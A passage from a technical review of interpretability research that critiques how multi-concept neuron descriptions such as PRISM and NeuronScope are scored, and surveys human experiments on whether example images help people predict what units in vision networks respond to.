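PRISM's results are more directly relevant to the number of descriptions, because the method gives every unit in a language model five phrases. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports that the best of a neuron's five phrases did far better than the single description GPT-4 wrote for that neuron in Bills and colleagues' study. Laura Kopf and colleagues, who developed PRISM, conclude that descriptions with several concepts are more accurate, but reporting only the best of five attempts would make almost any method look better.

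### From 1,000 excerpts to five phrases

PRISM describes a unit in three steps:

1. Run a large collection of web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and average the unit's activation over each excerpt. Take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of these averages.
2. Turn each excerpt into an embedding, and sort the embeddings into five groups with k-means.
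3. Show the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 strongest excerpts from each group, with the most active words in brackets, and ask for a short phrase that says what they have in common.

The 1,000 strongest excerpts out of ten million would cover only the top 0.01%. PRISM's wider sample gives less common kinds of text a better chance of appearing.

Kopf and colleagues then test each phrase on new text. They took the idea from *CoSy* (2024), which tests descriptions of units in vision networks by generating images from them. For PRISM, Gemini writes ten texts that include whatever the phrase describes. The control is 1,000 randomly chosen texts from another collection. The score is again an AUC, in this case the chance that a randomly chosen generated text activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control text:

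$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a<b]}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}$$

A<sub>0</sub> lists the activations for the control texts, and A<sub>1</sub> lists those for the generated texts. The term 1[a < b] is 1 if the control text activates the unit less than the generated text does, and 0 otherwise, so higher scores are better. Suppose two generated texts activate a unit at 3 and 1, and two control texts activate it at 0 and 2. The generated text has the higher activation in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A phrase unrelated to the unit should score about 0.5.

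Kopf and colleagues scored about 60 units from each of four models, 20 from each of three layers:

| Units | Best of five phrases | Average of five phrases | Single descriptions from other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.54, 0.55, 0.59 |
| GPT-2 Small, sparse autoencoder directions | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53, 0.54, 0.57 |
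| Gemma 2, sparse autoencoder directions | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 |

(The final version of the paper also gives 0.53 for a second single-description method on GPT-2 XL. That entry repeats the one for GPT-2 Small in every digit, so it is probably a misprint.)

The best of the five phrases did much better than the single descriptions for neurons, but not for directions. The average phrase was about as good as a single description on GPT-2 XL and worse everywhere else.

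The scores for GPT-2 Small are hard to interpret because a sparse autoencoder's directions are inactive on most text. Even with the best of five phrases, the generated texts had a higher average activation than the controls for only 29% of the directions. Many of the comparisons were probably ties at zero. The printed formula gives no credit for ties, which would push the AUC far below 0.5. The program therefore probably counted each tie as half a win, as is usual, so a score close to 0.5 here may mean that the generated texts failed to activate the direction.

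### Picking the best of five

Suppose a unit's five phrases are worthless, and their scores fall at random anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The average score is 0.5. The highest of the five, however, averages

$$0.3 + 0.4 \times \tfrac{5}{6} = 0.63$$

Some of this variation is unavoidable, because each score depends on only ten generated texts. If those texts were no different from the controls, the AUC would still have a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the best of five scores would average about 0.61.

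Kopf and colleagues ran a control that shows how large the effect is in practice. They scored neurons in GPT-2 XL with phrases that PRISM had written for other neurons. The average phrase scored 0.52, close to chance, but the best of five scored 0.65, slightly higher than GPT-4's descriptions scored on the neurons they were written for.

PRISM's own phrases did better than the borrowed ones by 0.20 when we compare the best of five, and by 0.13 when we compare averages, so they clearly contain information about the neurons. But the borrowed phrases were descriptions of other neurons, so this comparison doesn't show whether five phrases are better than one good description of the same neuron.

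We can also work out how the other four phrases did. If the best scores 0.85 and all five average 0.65, the other four average

$$\frac{5 \times 0.65 - 0.85}{4} = 0.60$$

The same calculation gives 0.49 for the borrowed phrases, so the remaining four still seem somewhat informative on GPT-2 XL. On Llama, those four average only 0.47, which is no better than chance. The best phrase's score of 0.71 is therefore no evidence that a typical Llama neuron has more than one meaning.

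In another result for Llama, the texts generated with the best of five phrases had a higher average activation than the controls for 82% of the neurons, compared with 51% for a typical phrase. Having five attempts could account for this difference, since at least one phrase would succeed for 97% of the neurons if the five succeeded or failed independently at the 51% rate.

### One phrase from the same method

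GPT-4's descriptions are an unsuitable baseline for judging the number of phrases, because they differ from PRISM's in many other ways. PRISM uses a newer language model and a different selection of text. Kopf and colleagues also ran PRISM on GPT-2 XL with different numbers of groups, which is a much better comparison:

| Phrases per neuron | Best phrase | Average phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
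| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

About half of PRISM's advantage over GPT-4's descriptions remains when PRISM writes only one phrase. That phrase scores 0.75, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4's. It is also better than a typical phrase from a list of five.

The other half of the advantage, from 0.75 to 0.85, looks much like the effect of having more attempts. In the example with worthless phrases, the best score averages 0.50 with one phrase, 0.60 with three, 0.63 with five and 0.66 with ten. The real scores rise by similar amounts. A single phrase also scores 0.23 higher than a single borrowed phrase, and the best of five scores 0.20 higher than the best of five borrowed phrases. These differences are uncertain with only 60 neurons, and scores near 1 have less room to rise. But the results give us no reason to think that dividing the excerpts into groups produced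 better descriptions overall.

To settle this, Gemini could write five phrases from the undivided set of excerpts as a control, and we could take the highest-scoring one. If that phrase also scored about 0.85, grouping the excerpts would not have improved the best score.

The size of PRISM's advantage also depends on which model writes the test texts:

| Writer of the test texts | Best of five | Average of five | GPT-4's description |
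|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Phi-4 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The best of PRISM's five descriptions always ranks first, as Kopf and colleagues emphasise, but when Phi-4 or Qwen writes them, it scores no higher than we would expect from the best of five uninformative phrases. GPT-4's single description also scores higher than PRISM's descriptions do on average, except when Gemini writes them.

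When Qwen wrote the phrases and Gemini wrote the test texts, the best of five again scored 0.85, so Gemini isn't favouring its own phrases. Gemini may write texts that fit the phrases better. If so, the lower scores understate how good the phrases are, but we would need natural text to find out.

### What the score leaves out

A more basic limitation of the AUC is that it measures whether texts that fit a phrase activate the unit, not whether the phrase covers everything that activates it. *LINE* (2026), which also describes units in vision networks, states the assumption behind this kind of test, which is that images matching an accurate label should activate the unit significantly more than random photographs do. A label can pass that test even if it leaves out half of what the unit responds to.

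A phrase's AUC falls if the phrase is too broad, but never because it is too narrow. Suppose a unit responds only to dogs and cats, and the control texts mention neither. Texts about dogs all activate the unit, so "dog" gets an AUC of 1, the same as "pet". If half of the texts for "animal" are about dogs or cats, "animal" gets 0.75, counting ties as half.

For the invented dog-and-car unit, "dogs' faces" alone would get a perfect score, so adding "car fronts" could not improve it, even though the unit needs both phrases. The rise in PRISM's best score therefore can't be evidence that the list covers more of a neuron's activity. Kopf and colleagues attribute the rise to the use of more groups, which isolates finer patterns, and the finest pattern may cover very little of that activity.

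The score is also unsuitable for descriptions of weak responses. Kopf and colleagues wrote phrases from excerpts in each quarter of a neuron's activation range. The best of five scored 0.85 for the top quarter but only 0.69 for the bottom one, little more than borrowed phrases scored. They conclude that stronger activations lead to better descriptions, but a phrase scores well only if its texts activate the neuron more than the controls do. Even a perfectly accurate phrase for text that leaves the neuron quiet should therefore get a low AUC.

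Kopf and colleagues also compared PRISM's descriptions with people's judgements. Seven people labelled the five groups of excerpts for each of eight units, then rated how alike the labels were, from 0 for very different to 1 for the same. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, their average rating was 0.40, and PRISM's automatic measure gave 0.38. The two measures generally agreed. But the participants saw groups that k-means had already made, so their ratings are evidence that PRISM's measure of the variety among those groups is close to people's, but don't show whether five different things activate the unit.

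Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of groups may miss some of a unit's most important concepts. In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues also criticise methods that fix the number in advance.

### Counting meanings by counting sentences

*NeuronScope* (2026) lets the number of descriptions vary. GPT-4o writes several rough explanations of a neuron from text that strongly activates it, then splits them into statements with one condition each, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". HDBSCAN groups similar statements, and the statement closest to the centre of each group becomes one of the neuron's explanations. GPT-4o then revises each explanation in up to five rounds, writing eight versions per round and keeping the one with the highest score.

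The average number of groups per neuron was between 4.5 and 5.5 in the four layers of Llama 3.1 8B that the study covered, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These are groups of sentences that GPT-4o wrote, not of the text that activated the neuron, though *NeuronScope* treats their number as the number of distinct concepts associated with a neuron. This applies even to the clear groups for the fifth-layer Llama neuron that responds to irregular strings of letters. Two similar sentences are enough to form a group. The study also used the 200 neurons in each layer that were active most often, which may have more varied inputs than most.

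One of the paper's own examples shows how unreliable the count of explanations can be. For neuron 8893 in the fifth layer of Llama, the method returned six explanations, including the symbol "#" at the start of a comment in Python code, the beginning of a comment line, and isolated symbols such as "#". These three could easily be one concept. The list may also leave out something that does activate the neuron, because GPT-4o's first rough explanation, that the neuron responds to words such as "calculate" and "compute", disappeared during the grouping.

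NeuronScope's score is again the simulation score, and revision raised it by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. In the fifth layer of Llama, for example, it rose from 0.45 to 0.51. But the baseline, NeuronScope without the revision step, has the same number of explanations per neuron, so the improvement is evidence for revising explanations rather than for having several.

Even that improvement may be partly a selection effect. With eight versions in each of five rounds, an explanation can have 40 chances to get a higher score. *NeuronScope* scores the versions on text that GPT-4o didn't use to write the explanations, but it doesn't mention a separate set for scoring the winner. If there was none, a version that scored well by luck would keep that score.

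An appendix prints NeuronScope's explanations for five Llama neurons beside the single descriptions from Dami Choi and colleagues' method, but gives no scores. For neuron 12085 in the fifth layer, the single description is the names of particular American cities, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope's three explanations are the word "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), cities known for a notable institution, and any town in the world. These are one concept at three levels of generality, and they lead to different predictions about an ordinary village. For another neuron, the single description is words for sequences and combinations, while one of NeuronScope's explanations is the pairing of "rabadon and void staff", two items from a video game. That explanation may be accurate for a few passages, but it is unlikely to help anyone predict the neuron's activity on other text.

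### Checking every concept

If a method proposes five concepts, we can test each one and discard those that fail. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do this for image classifiers. They first leave out units without a clear preference, which they define as those whose 99th-percentile activation isn't much higher than their median. For each remaining unit, they crop the 20 top-activating images to the most active region and group the crops, using the silhouette score to choose the number of groups. They then use CLIP to find the two concepts that best match each group.

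They then generate new images of each concept and measure its activation rate, the share of these images that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do. For one unit in ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The activation rate was 98% for the first concept but only 26% for the second. The beards probably appeared in the top images only because many of the curly-haired animals had them. Using only the higher of the two rates would have given a score of 98% and left the false concept in the description.

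The results for ResNet-50 show how much each part of the method contributes:

| Method | Average activation rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 86% |
| Without grouping the images | 82% |
| Without leaving out units that lack a clear preference | 78% |
| Without testing the concepts | 73% |
| Without any of these steps | 46% |
| CLIP-Dissect, one concept per unit | 58% |

The 86% is partly a result of filtering. Ji and colleagues calculate the average rate, discard every concept below it, and then average the rest. If five concepts had rates of 98%, 90%, 80%, 40% and 26%, the average would be 67%. Discarding the last two would raise it to 89% without making any concept more accurate. The 73% from the version without testing is fairer to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 58%, although that version still leaves out the units without a clear preference.

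Grouping the images raised the activation rate by about five percentage points. This is modest evidence that what a few similar images share is easier to name than what 20 assorted images share. But the activation rate, like the AUC, doesn't show how much of a unit's activity is covered by the concepts a method keeps. A method could get a very high rate by keeping one narrow concept per unit.

Several concepts can also survive for a unit whose activity has a single source. For one unit in ViT-B/16, Ji and colleagues' method gave two descriptions, including "bristles of various colors", while other methods gave labels such as "brush". A photograph of a brush usually shows its bristles, so images of either could activate the unit for the same reason.

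Generated images can also be poor substitutes for real ones. When Ji and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on satellite photographs, the method's activation rate fell to 75% and CLIP-Dissect's to 43%. The generated images looked quite different from views from above, so some correct concepts may have failed the test.

### A fairer test

To find out whether several descriptions are better than one, we should score the whole description on natural inputs that played no part in writing it. We would use one part of the data to write descriptions, another to choose between versions, and a third for the final score. The third part should include inputs from the unit's whole range of activation, in their usual proportions. Otherwise, a description that ignores weak responses or predicts a strong response to everything could score too high.

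A person or a model would read the complete description and predict the unit's activation on each input. The score should depend on the whole description rather than on the best phrase chosen afterwards, so that a false phrase lowers the score by producing wrong predictions.

In an invented example, a unit is tested on 1,000 photographs. Forty show dogs and activate the unit at 6, thirty show cars and activate it at 5, and fifty show birds and don't activate it. The rest show none of these and don't activate it. The reader predicts the same activation for every photograph that fits any of the phrases, and zero for the others. A phrase's accuracy is the share of the photographs fitting it that activate the unit. Coverage is the share of the unit's total activation that comes from photographs fitting at least one phrase.

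| Description | Accuracy of best phrase | Average accuracy | Coverage | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 100% | 100% | 62% | 0.80 |
| Poodles; spaniels; other dogs | 100% | 100% | 62% | 0.80 |
| Dogs; birds | 100% | 50% | 62% | 0.50 |
| Animals | 44% | 44% | 62% | 0.50 |
| Dogs; cars | 100% | 100% | 100% | over 0.99 |
| "Dogs or cars" | 100% | 100% | 100% | over 0.99 |

Every description except "animals" gets a perfect score if it is judged only by its best phrase. The correlation distinguishes the useful second phrase (cars) from the redundant ones (breeds of dog) and the false one (birds). Accuracy and coverage then show why a description scored badly. "Dogs" leaves out cars, while "dogs; birds" leaves out cars and wrongly includes birds.

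The rival descriptions should be equally long, since 40 words usually convey more information than eight. The same writer should produce them from the same examples, with the same number of attempts. One rival would describe a single concept in detail, such as dogs' faces with dark eyes and floppy ears. Another would combine two concepts in one description, such as "dogs or cars". If the combined description predicted the unit's activity as well as a list of separate descriptions, and both did better than the detailed single concept, then explaining the unit would require two concepts but not two separate descriptions. If the list did better than the combined description, the reader might just find lists easier to use.

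We would also need a control that, like PRISM's, uses phrases borrowed from other units, but scores them together as a complete list of the same length. Because PRISM's scores changed so much with the writer of the test texts, at least two different people or models should make the predictions.

Oikarinen and Weng's test of weighted sums on image classifiers already meets some of these conditions. But it didn't match the descriptions for length or include borrowed ones, so we can't tell exactly how much of the weighted sums' advantage came from having more concepts.

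Better prediction would still not show that both concepts matter to the network. Barez and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic only if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour for both. To test the dog-and-car unit, we would suppress it on photographs of dogs and see whether the network became worse at recognising dogs, then do the same with cars. Gupta and Kumar's patch swaps can't replace this test, because the swaps measured the channel's activation rather than the network's output.

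Gupta and Kumar suggest using their index to screen for promising polysemantic units. That makes sense for finding examples, but a test on those units alone would favour longer lists. It would be better to choose units at random and report how many benefit from a second concept. If a second concept helps a lot for a fifth of the units and slightly hurts the rest, the average gain could be close to zero even though some units clearly need it.

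## Whether images help people understand a unit

Most of the scores so far came from programs or models that stood in for human readers. But researchers make images of units for people to look at, so we also need to know whether someone who has seen several images can predict a unit's behaviour better than someone who has seen one. Several teams have tested these kinds of predictions with people. They varied the number of images and compared synthetic images with photographs, but they didn't sort the images into labelled groups.

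### One image or nine

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested single channels of InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a channel very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would give the right answer half of the time.

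In the first experiment, ten people who already knew about such networks judged 45 channels. They chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs as examples and in 82% with synthetic images. With no examples, they did little better than guessing. Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a baseline, and were surprised that the photographs worked better.

In a second experiment, they varied the number of examples. This time there were 23 participants, 13 of them without a background in the subject, and 80 channels:

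| Examples | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

This is the most direct evidence that several images help people more than one does. Accuracy also improved when participants saw more examples, or when they saw weakly activating ones too. But we can't credit the whole difference between the rows to the nine strongly activating images, because the second row also adds nine weakly activating ones. Three participants said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. If the weakly activating images all show food and one of the new photographs shows food, the answer is probably the other photograph, whatever the channel responds to.

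The improvement also doesn't show that the channels responded to several different things, since extra examples can help even with a channel that responds only to dogs' faces. If the only example shows a dog on grass, a participant choosing between a dog indoors and an empty lawn can't tell which is right. Nine photographs of dogs in different places would make the answer clear.

Borowski and colleagues made the synthetic images with the diversity term from *Feature Visualization*, so the images were varied. Yet people did no better with 18 of them than with a single photograph. Accuracy with 18 synthetic images was ten points lower than in the first experiment, while accuracy with 18 photographs barely changed, so the results for synthetic images may depend more on which channels the researchers choose than the results for photographs do.

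The examples for the channels people found hardest often looked very different from each other. For one such channel, four of ten people chose correctly when shown synthetic images, but nine did when shown photographs. Ten answers per channel are too few for firm conclusions, but a varied set of images might confuse people unless someone sorts it for them.

### Covering part of a photograph

If synthetic images isolate the cause of a unit's activation better than photographs do, people who have seen the synthetic images should be better at predicting how the unit's activation changes when part of a photograph is removed.

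*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this prediction, again on InceptionV1. The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. The researchers recruited 323 people online and kept the 250 who passed their quality checks, 50 for each kind of example.

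People who saw nine synthetic images were right 67% of the time. Those who saw photographs did about as well, whether the photographs were intact or blurred everywhere except the most important patch. People who saw a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images did no better, although Olah and colleagues had recommended using both together.

People who saw no examples were right 60% of the time, probably because covering the main object in a photograph usually matters more than covering the background. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By that measure, the nine synthetic images added only seven percentage points. The two researchers who led the study also took the test, and the choice of examples made little difference to their results either.

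Newer synthetic images may be more helpful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar two-choice test with 174 participants, who predicted more accurately from images made with MACO than from the older kind. However, the test used units from the output layer, each of which represents one class, so the improvement may not carry over to hidden units that respond to unrelated things.

### Larger networks and harder photographs

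Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found no sign that larger networks have enough units to give each concept its own. If they did, a single image would be enough to explain each unit. They ran the two-choice test on 767 units from nine networks, with 30 people judging each unit from nine strongly and nine weakly activating examples. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable weights, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

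With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for each of the nine networks. None of the networks was easier to understand than InceptionV1, the smallest and one of the oldest. Photographs also worked better than synthetic images for all nine, so Borowski and colleagues' result was not specific to one network.

Most networks showed no clear trend in difficulty from early to late layers, and in two CLIP networks people found the later layers easier to judge. If units in later layers have more facets, as Nguyen and colleagues concluded, this didn't generally make them harder to judge.

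The 80% accuracy was for two new photographs at opposite extremes, one among the most activating in the dataset and the other among the least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, accuracy fell sharply. With synthetic examples, it was close to chance even for photographs at the 99th percentile, which still activate a unit more than 99% of photographs do. People had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most, but not how it responds to others.

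Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair because the less extreme photographs might show a different kind of thing, which the examples would not help people recognise. They rejected this because the distribution of activations had one peak and tapered off smoothly. However, the content of the photographs can change even when the distribution is smooth. Oikarinen and Weng's channel 136, for example, responds most strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs, so nine photographs of snow would not help anyone recognise that a dog activates it.

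Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with the two-choice test. They replaced the nine strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry little or no information about what activates it. If people had been relying on the original examples, their accuracy should have dropped to chance, 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

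The weakly activating examples evidently allowed some people to work out the answer by elimination. In the 2023 study, accuracy was 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 scores slightly higher once we subtract what people can achieve by elimination. The same problem affects Borowski and colleagues' comparison of one image with 18, because only the larger set included weakly activating images.

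### When the pictures mislead

People can only learn from a visualisation if it reflects what the unit does. Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to InceptionV1 to show how misleading a visualisation can be. The circuit contains a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images produced during activation maximisation, which is easy because the search starts from noise. The altered unit still responds to feathers in photographs, but it responds to doughnuts in synthetic images. Anyone who visualises the unit will see a doughnut, although it ignores doughnuts in photographs.

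Altering every unit in the last layer in this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Geirhos and colleagues also used a second method, which needs no classifier, to make all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

Showing more images would not reveal that the feather unit had been altered. Ten searches on it would produce ten images of doughnuts, perhaps in different colours, and their agreement might make us more confident in the wrong answer.

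Ordinary networks don't contain such a circuit, but they may still process synthetic images and photographs differently. Geirhos and colleagues recorded which units in earlier layers of InceptionV1 were activated by synthetic images of its class units. They compared these activations with those from photographs of the same class and of other classes. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. A synthetic image of a cat would score close to 1 if the network processed it like a photograph of a cat.

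The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, where a synthetic cat was no more similar to a real cat than an aeroplane was. The similarity rose only in the last third. So a synthetic image can strongly activate the "cat" unit without showing how photographs of cats usually activate it.

These synthetic images came from the method in *Feature Visualization*. Nguyen and colleagues' images start from averages of real photographs, so the network might process them more like photographs. We could run the same check on each of their ten images for a unit. For the "bell pepper" unit, the image of green peppers on the plant should produce activations closer to those from photographs of green peppers than to those from photographs of red ones. If it didn't, we would have little reason to treat it as an account of that facet.

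Even perfect images of a unit's strongest inputs would not tell us how it responds to other inputs. Suppose we know that a unit's activation is always between 0 and 10. If we predict 5 for every photograph, we can never be wrong by more than 5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing the inputs with the highest and lowest activations doesn't let us guarantee a smaller maximum error, even if we also know the unit belongs to a trained neural network. It doesn't even guarantee that we can tell whether a new photograph's activation will be closer to the top or bottom of the range.

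Even the ten images that activate a unit most strongly don't fully describe its behaviour, because two units can share the same ten and still respond very differently to other images. For example, two units might have the same top ten images, five of dogs and five of cars, while only one of them also responds to birds at half strength.

This result concerns the worst case, so images may still be useful for typical units. People in the two-choice tests did learn something from them. The limit also applies to photographs, and someone could build a network whose top-activating photographs were misleading. Photographs do have an advantage over synthetic images, because the network necessarily processes them as it processes other photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore what a unit might do, not to confirm it, and always combining them with other methods.

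### Are directions easier to understand?

If people struggle to understand units because each responds to several things, they should find it easier to recognise what a learned direction responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, with three experiments involving 560 participants and 80 units from ResNet-50.

For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to find ten directions in the layer's activations. This technique represents each photograph's activations as a sum of parts, without subtracting any. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it found a separate small set of directions for each unit. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 photographs. Some participants saw photographs that activated the original unit, and others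 saw photographs that activated this direction.

People chose the right new photograph more often for the directions than for the units, and the difference was largest in the deepest layers. Setting a direction to zero also lowered the score for the image's class more than setting a unit to zero did, so in that sense the network relied more on the directions.

These results are good evidence that people recognise one pattern more easily than a mixture. But the experiments compared a whole unit with only one of its ten parts. For the dog-and-car unit, the chosen part might respond only to dogs. Participants would then easily recognise another dog without knowing that the unit also responds to cars. To find out whether the parts help people understand the unit, researchers would have to show participants more than one part and then ask about the unit itself.

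The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice test with two other tasks, using directions from sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers. Participants saw one synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated a direction, and maps of where in each photograph the direction was active. Some then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected it to be active, and others described it in words. The researchers analysed answers from 377 people. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median score for clicking ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a network trained on labelled photographs.

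People were most confident when describing DINOv2's directions, even though these had the lowest scores for clicking and the least agreement between descriptions. A set of images can therefore make people feel sure they understand a unit when they understand little of it. This is a good reason not to rely on ratings of how clear the images are, such as those Zhou and colleagues collected for their sampling method.

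Colin and colleagues chose directions so that each would stand for a single concept. If some directions stand for two concepts, low agreement between people's descriptions is hard to interpret, because one person might write "dogs" and another "cars", and both would be right. Everyone saw the same kinds of example, so the study doesn't show whether nine photographs were better than one.

### The missing experiment

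These studies tested whether more images help, but not whether it helps to choose images from separate groups, arrange them by group, or label the groups, as someone who thinks a unit has several sources would do. PRISM's small check and *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also involved human participants, but they compared automatic measures of polysemanticity with people's impressions of the examples.

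A simple calculation shows why the usual two-choice test could miss the benefit of grouping. Suppose 90% of the photographs that most activate a unit show dogs and 10% show cars. If we pick nine of them at random, the chance that none shows a car is

$$0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

A participant who sees only dogs will have to guess when the right answer is a car. If the test photographs also come from the top of the list, cars will be the right answer in only 10% of trials. Always including a car among the examples would then raise average accuracy by

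$$0.39 \times 0.10 \times 0.5 \approx 0.02$$

or two percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 90% to 92%, we would need about 3,200 independent answers for each set of examples. In their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues had 460. But in the trials where the answer is a car, the rise would be about 19 points. The test therefore has to include enough photographs of each kind, and report the results for each kind separately.

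To separate the possible benefits, different people could see different sets of examples for the same unit:

| Set | Examples | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | What people can guess |
| B | The single most activating photograph | One image |
| C | Nine top-activating photographs | More images |
| D | Nine photographs, three from each of three groups, shuffled | Choosing from every group |
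| E | The same nine, arranged by group | Arranging the images |
| F | The same nine, arranged by group, with a phrase for each group | Labelling the groups |
| G | The same nine, in three random groups | Whether any arrangement would do |

Sets C to G all contain nine photographs, so the number of images can't explain a difference between them. If E is better than D but no better than G, people may find three rows of three easier to look at. Synthetic versions of B, C and E would show whether Nguyen and colleagues' ten images help people, or whether photographs from the same groups help more.

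Participants should predict how strongly each new photograph activates the unit, and the photographs should include some that activate it weakly or not at all. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used a similar task with 21 initial participants, who rated the activation in each of 16 parts of an image as low, medium or high. They took 25 minutes on average to cover two directions, one for bare branches and one for water. Asking for one rating per photograph would allow researchers to test far more units.

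The experiment could also include the artificial unit from the proposed test of ICA, made by adding a dog channel to a car channel. If grouping the images helped people understand this unit but not the dog channel alone, the benefit would come from showing them separate sources. If grouping helped equally with both, it would be a good way to present images, but its benefit wouldn't be evidence that a unit has several sources.
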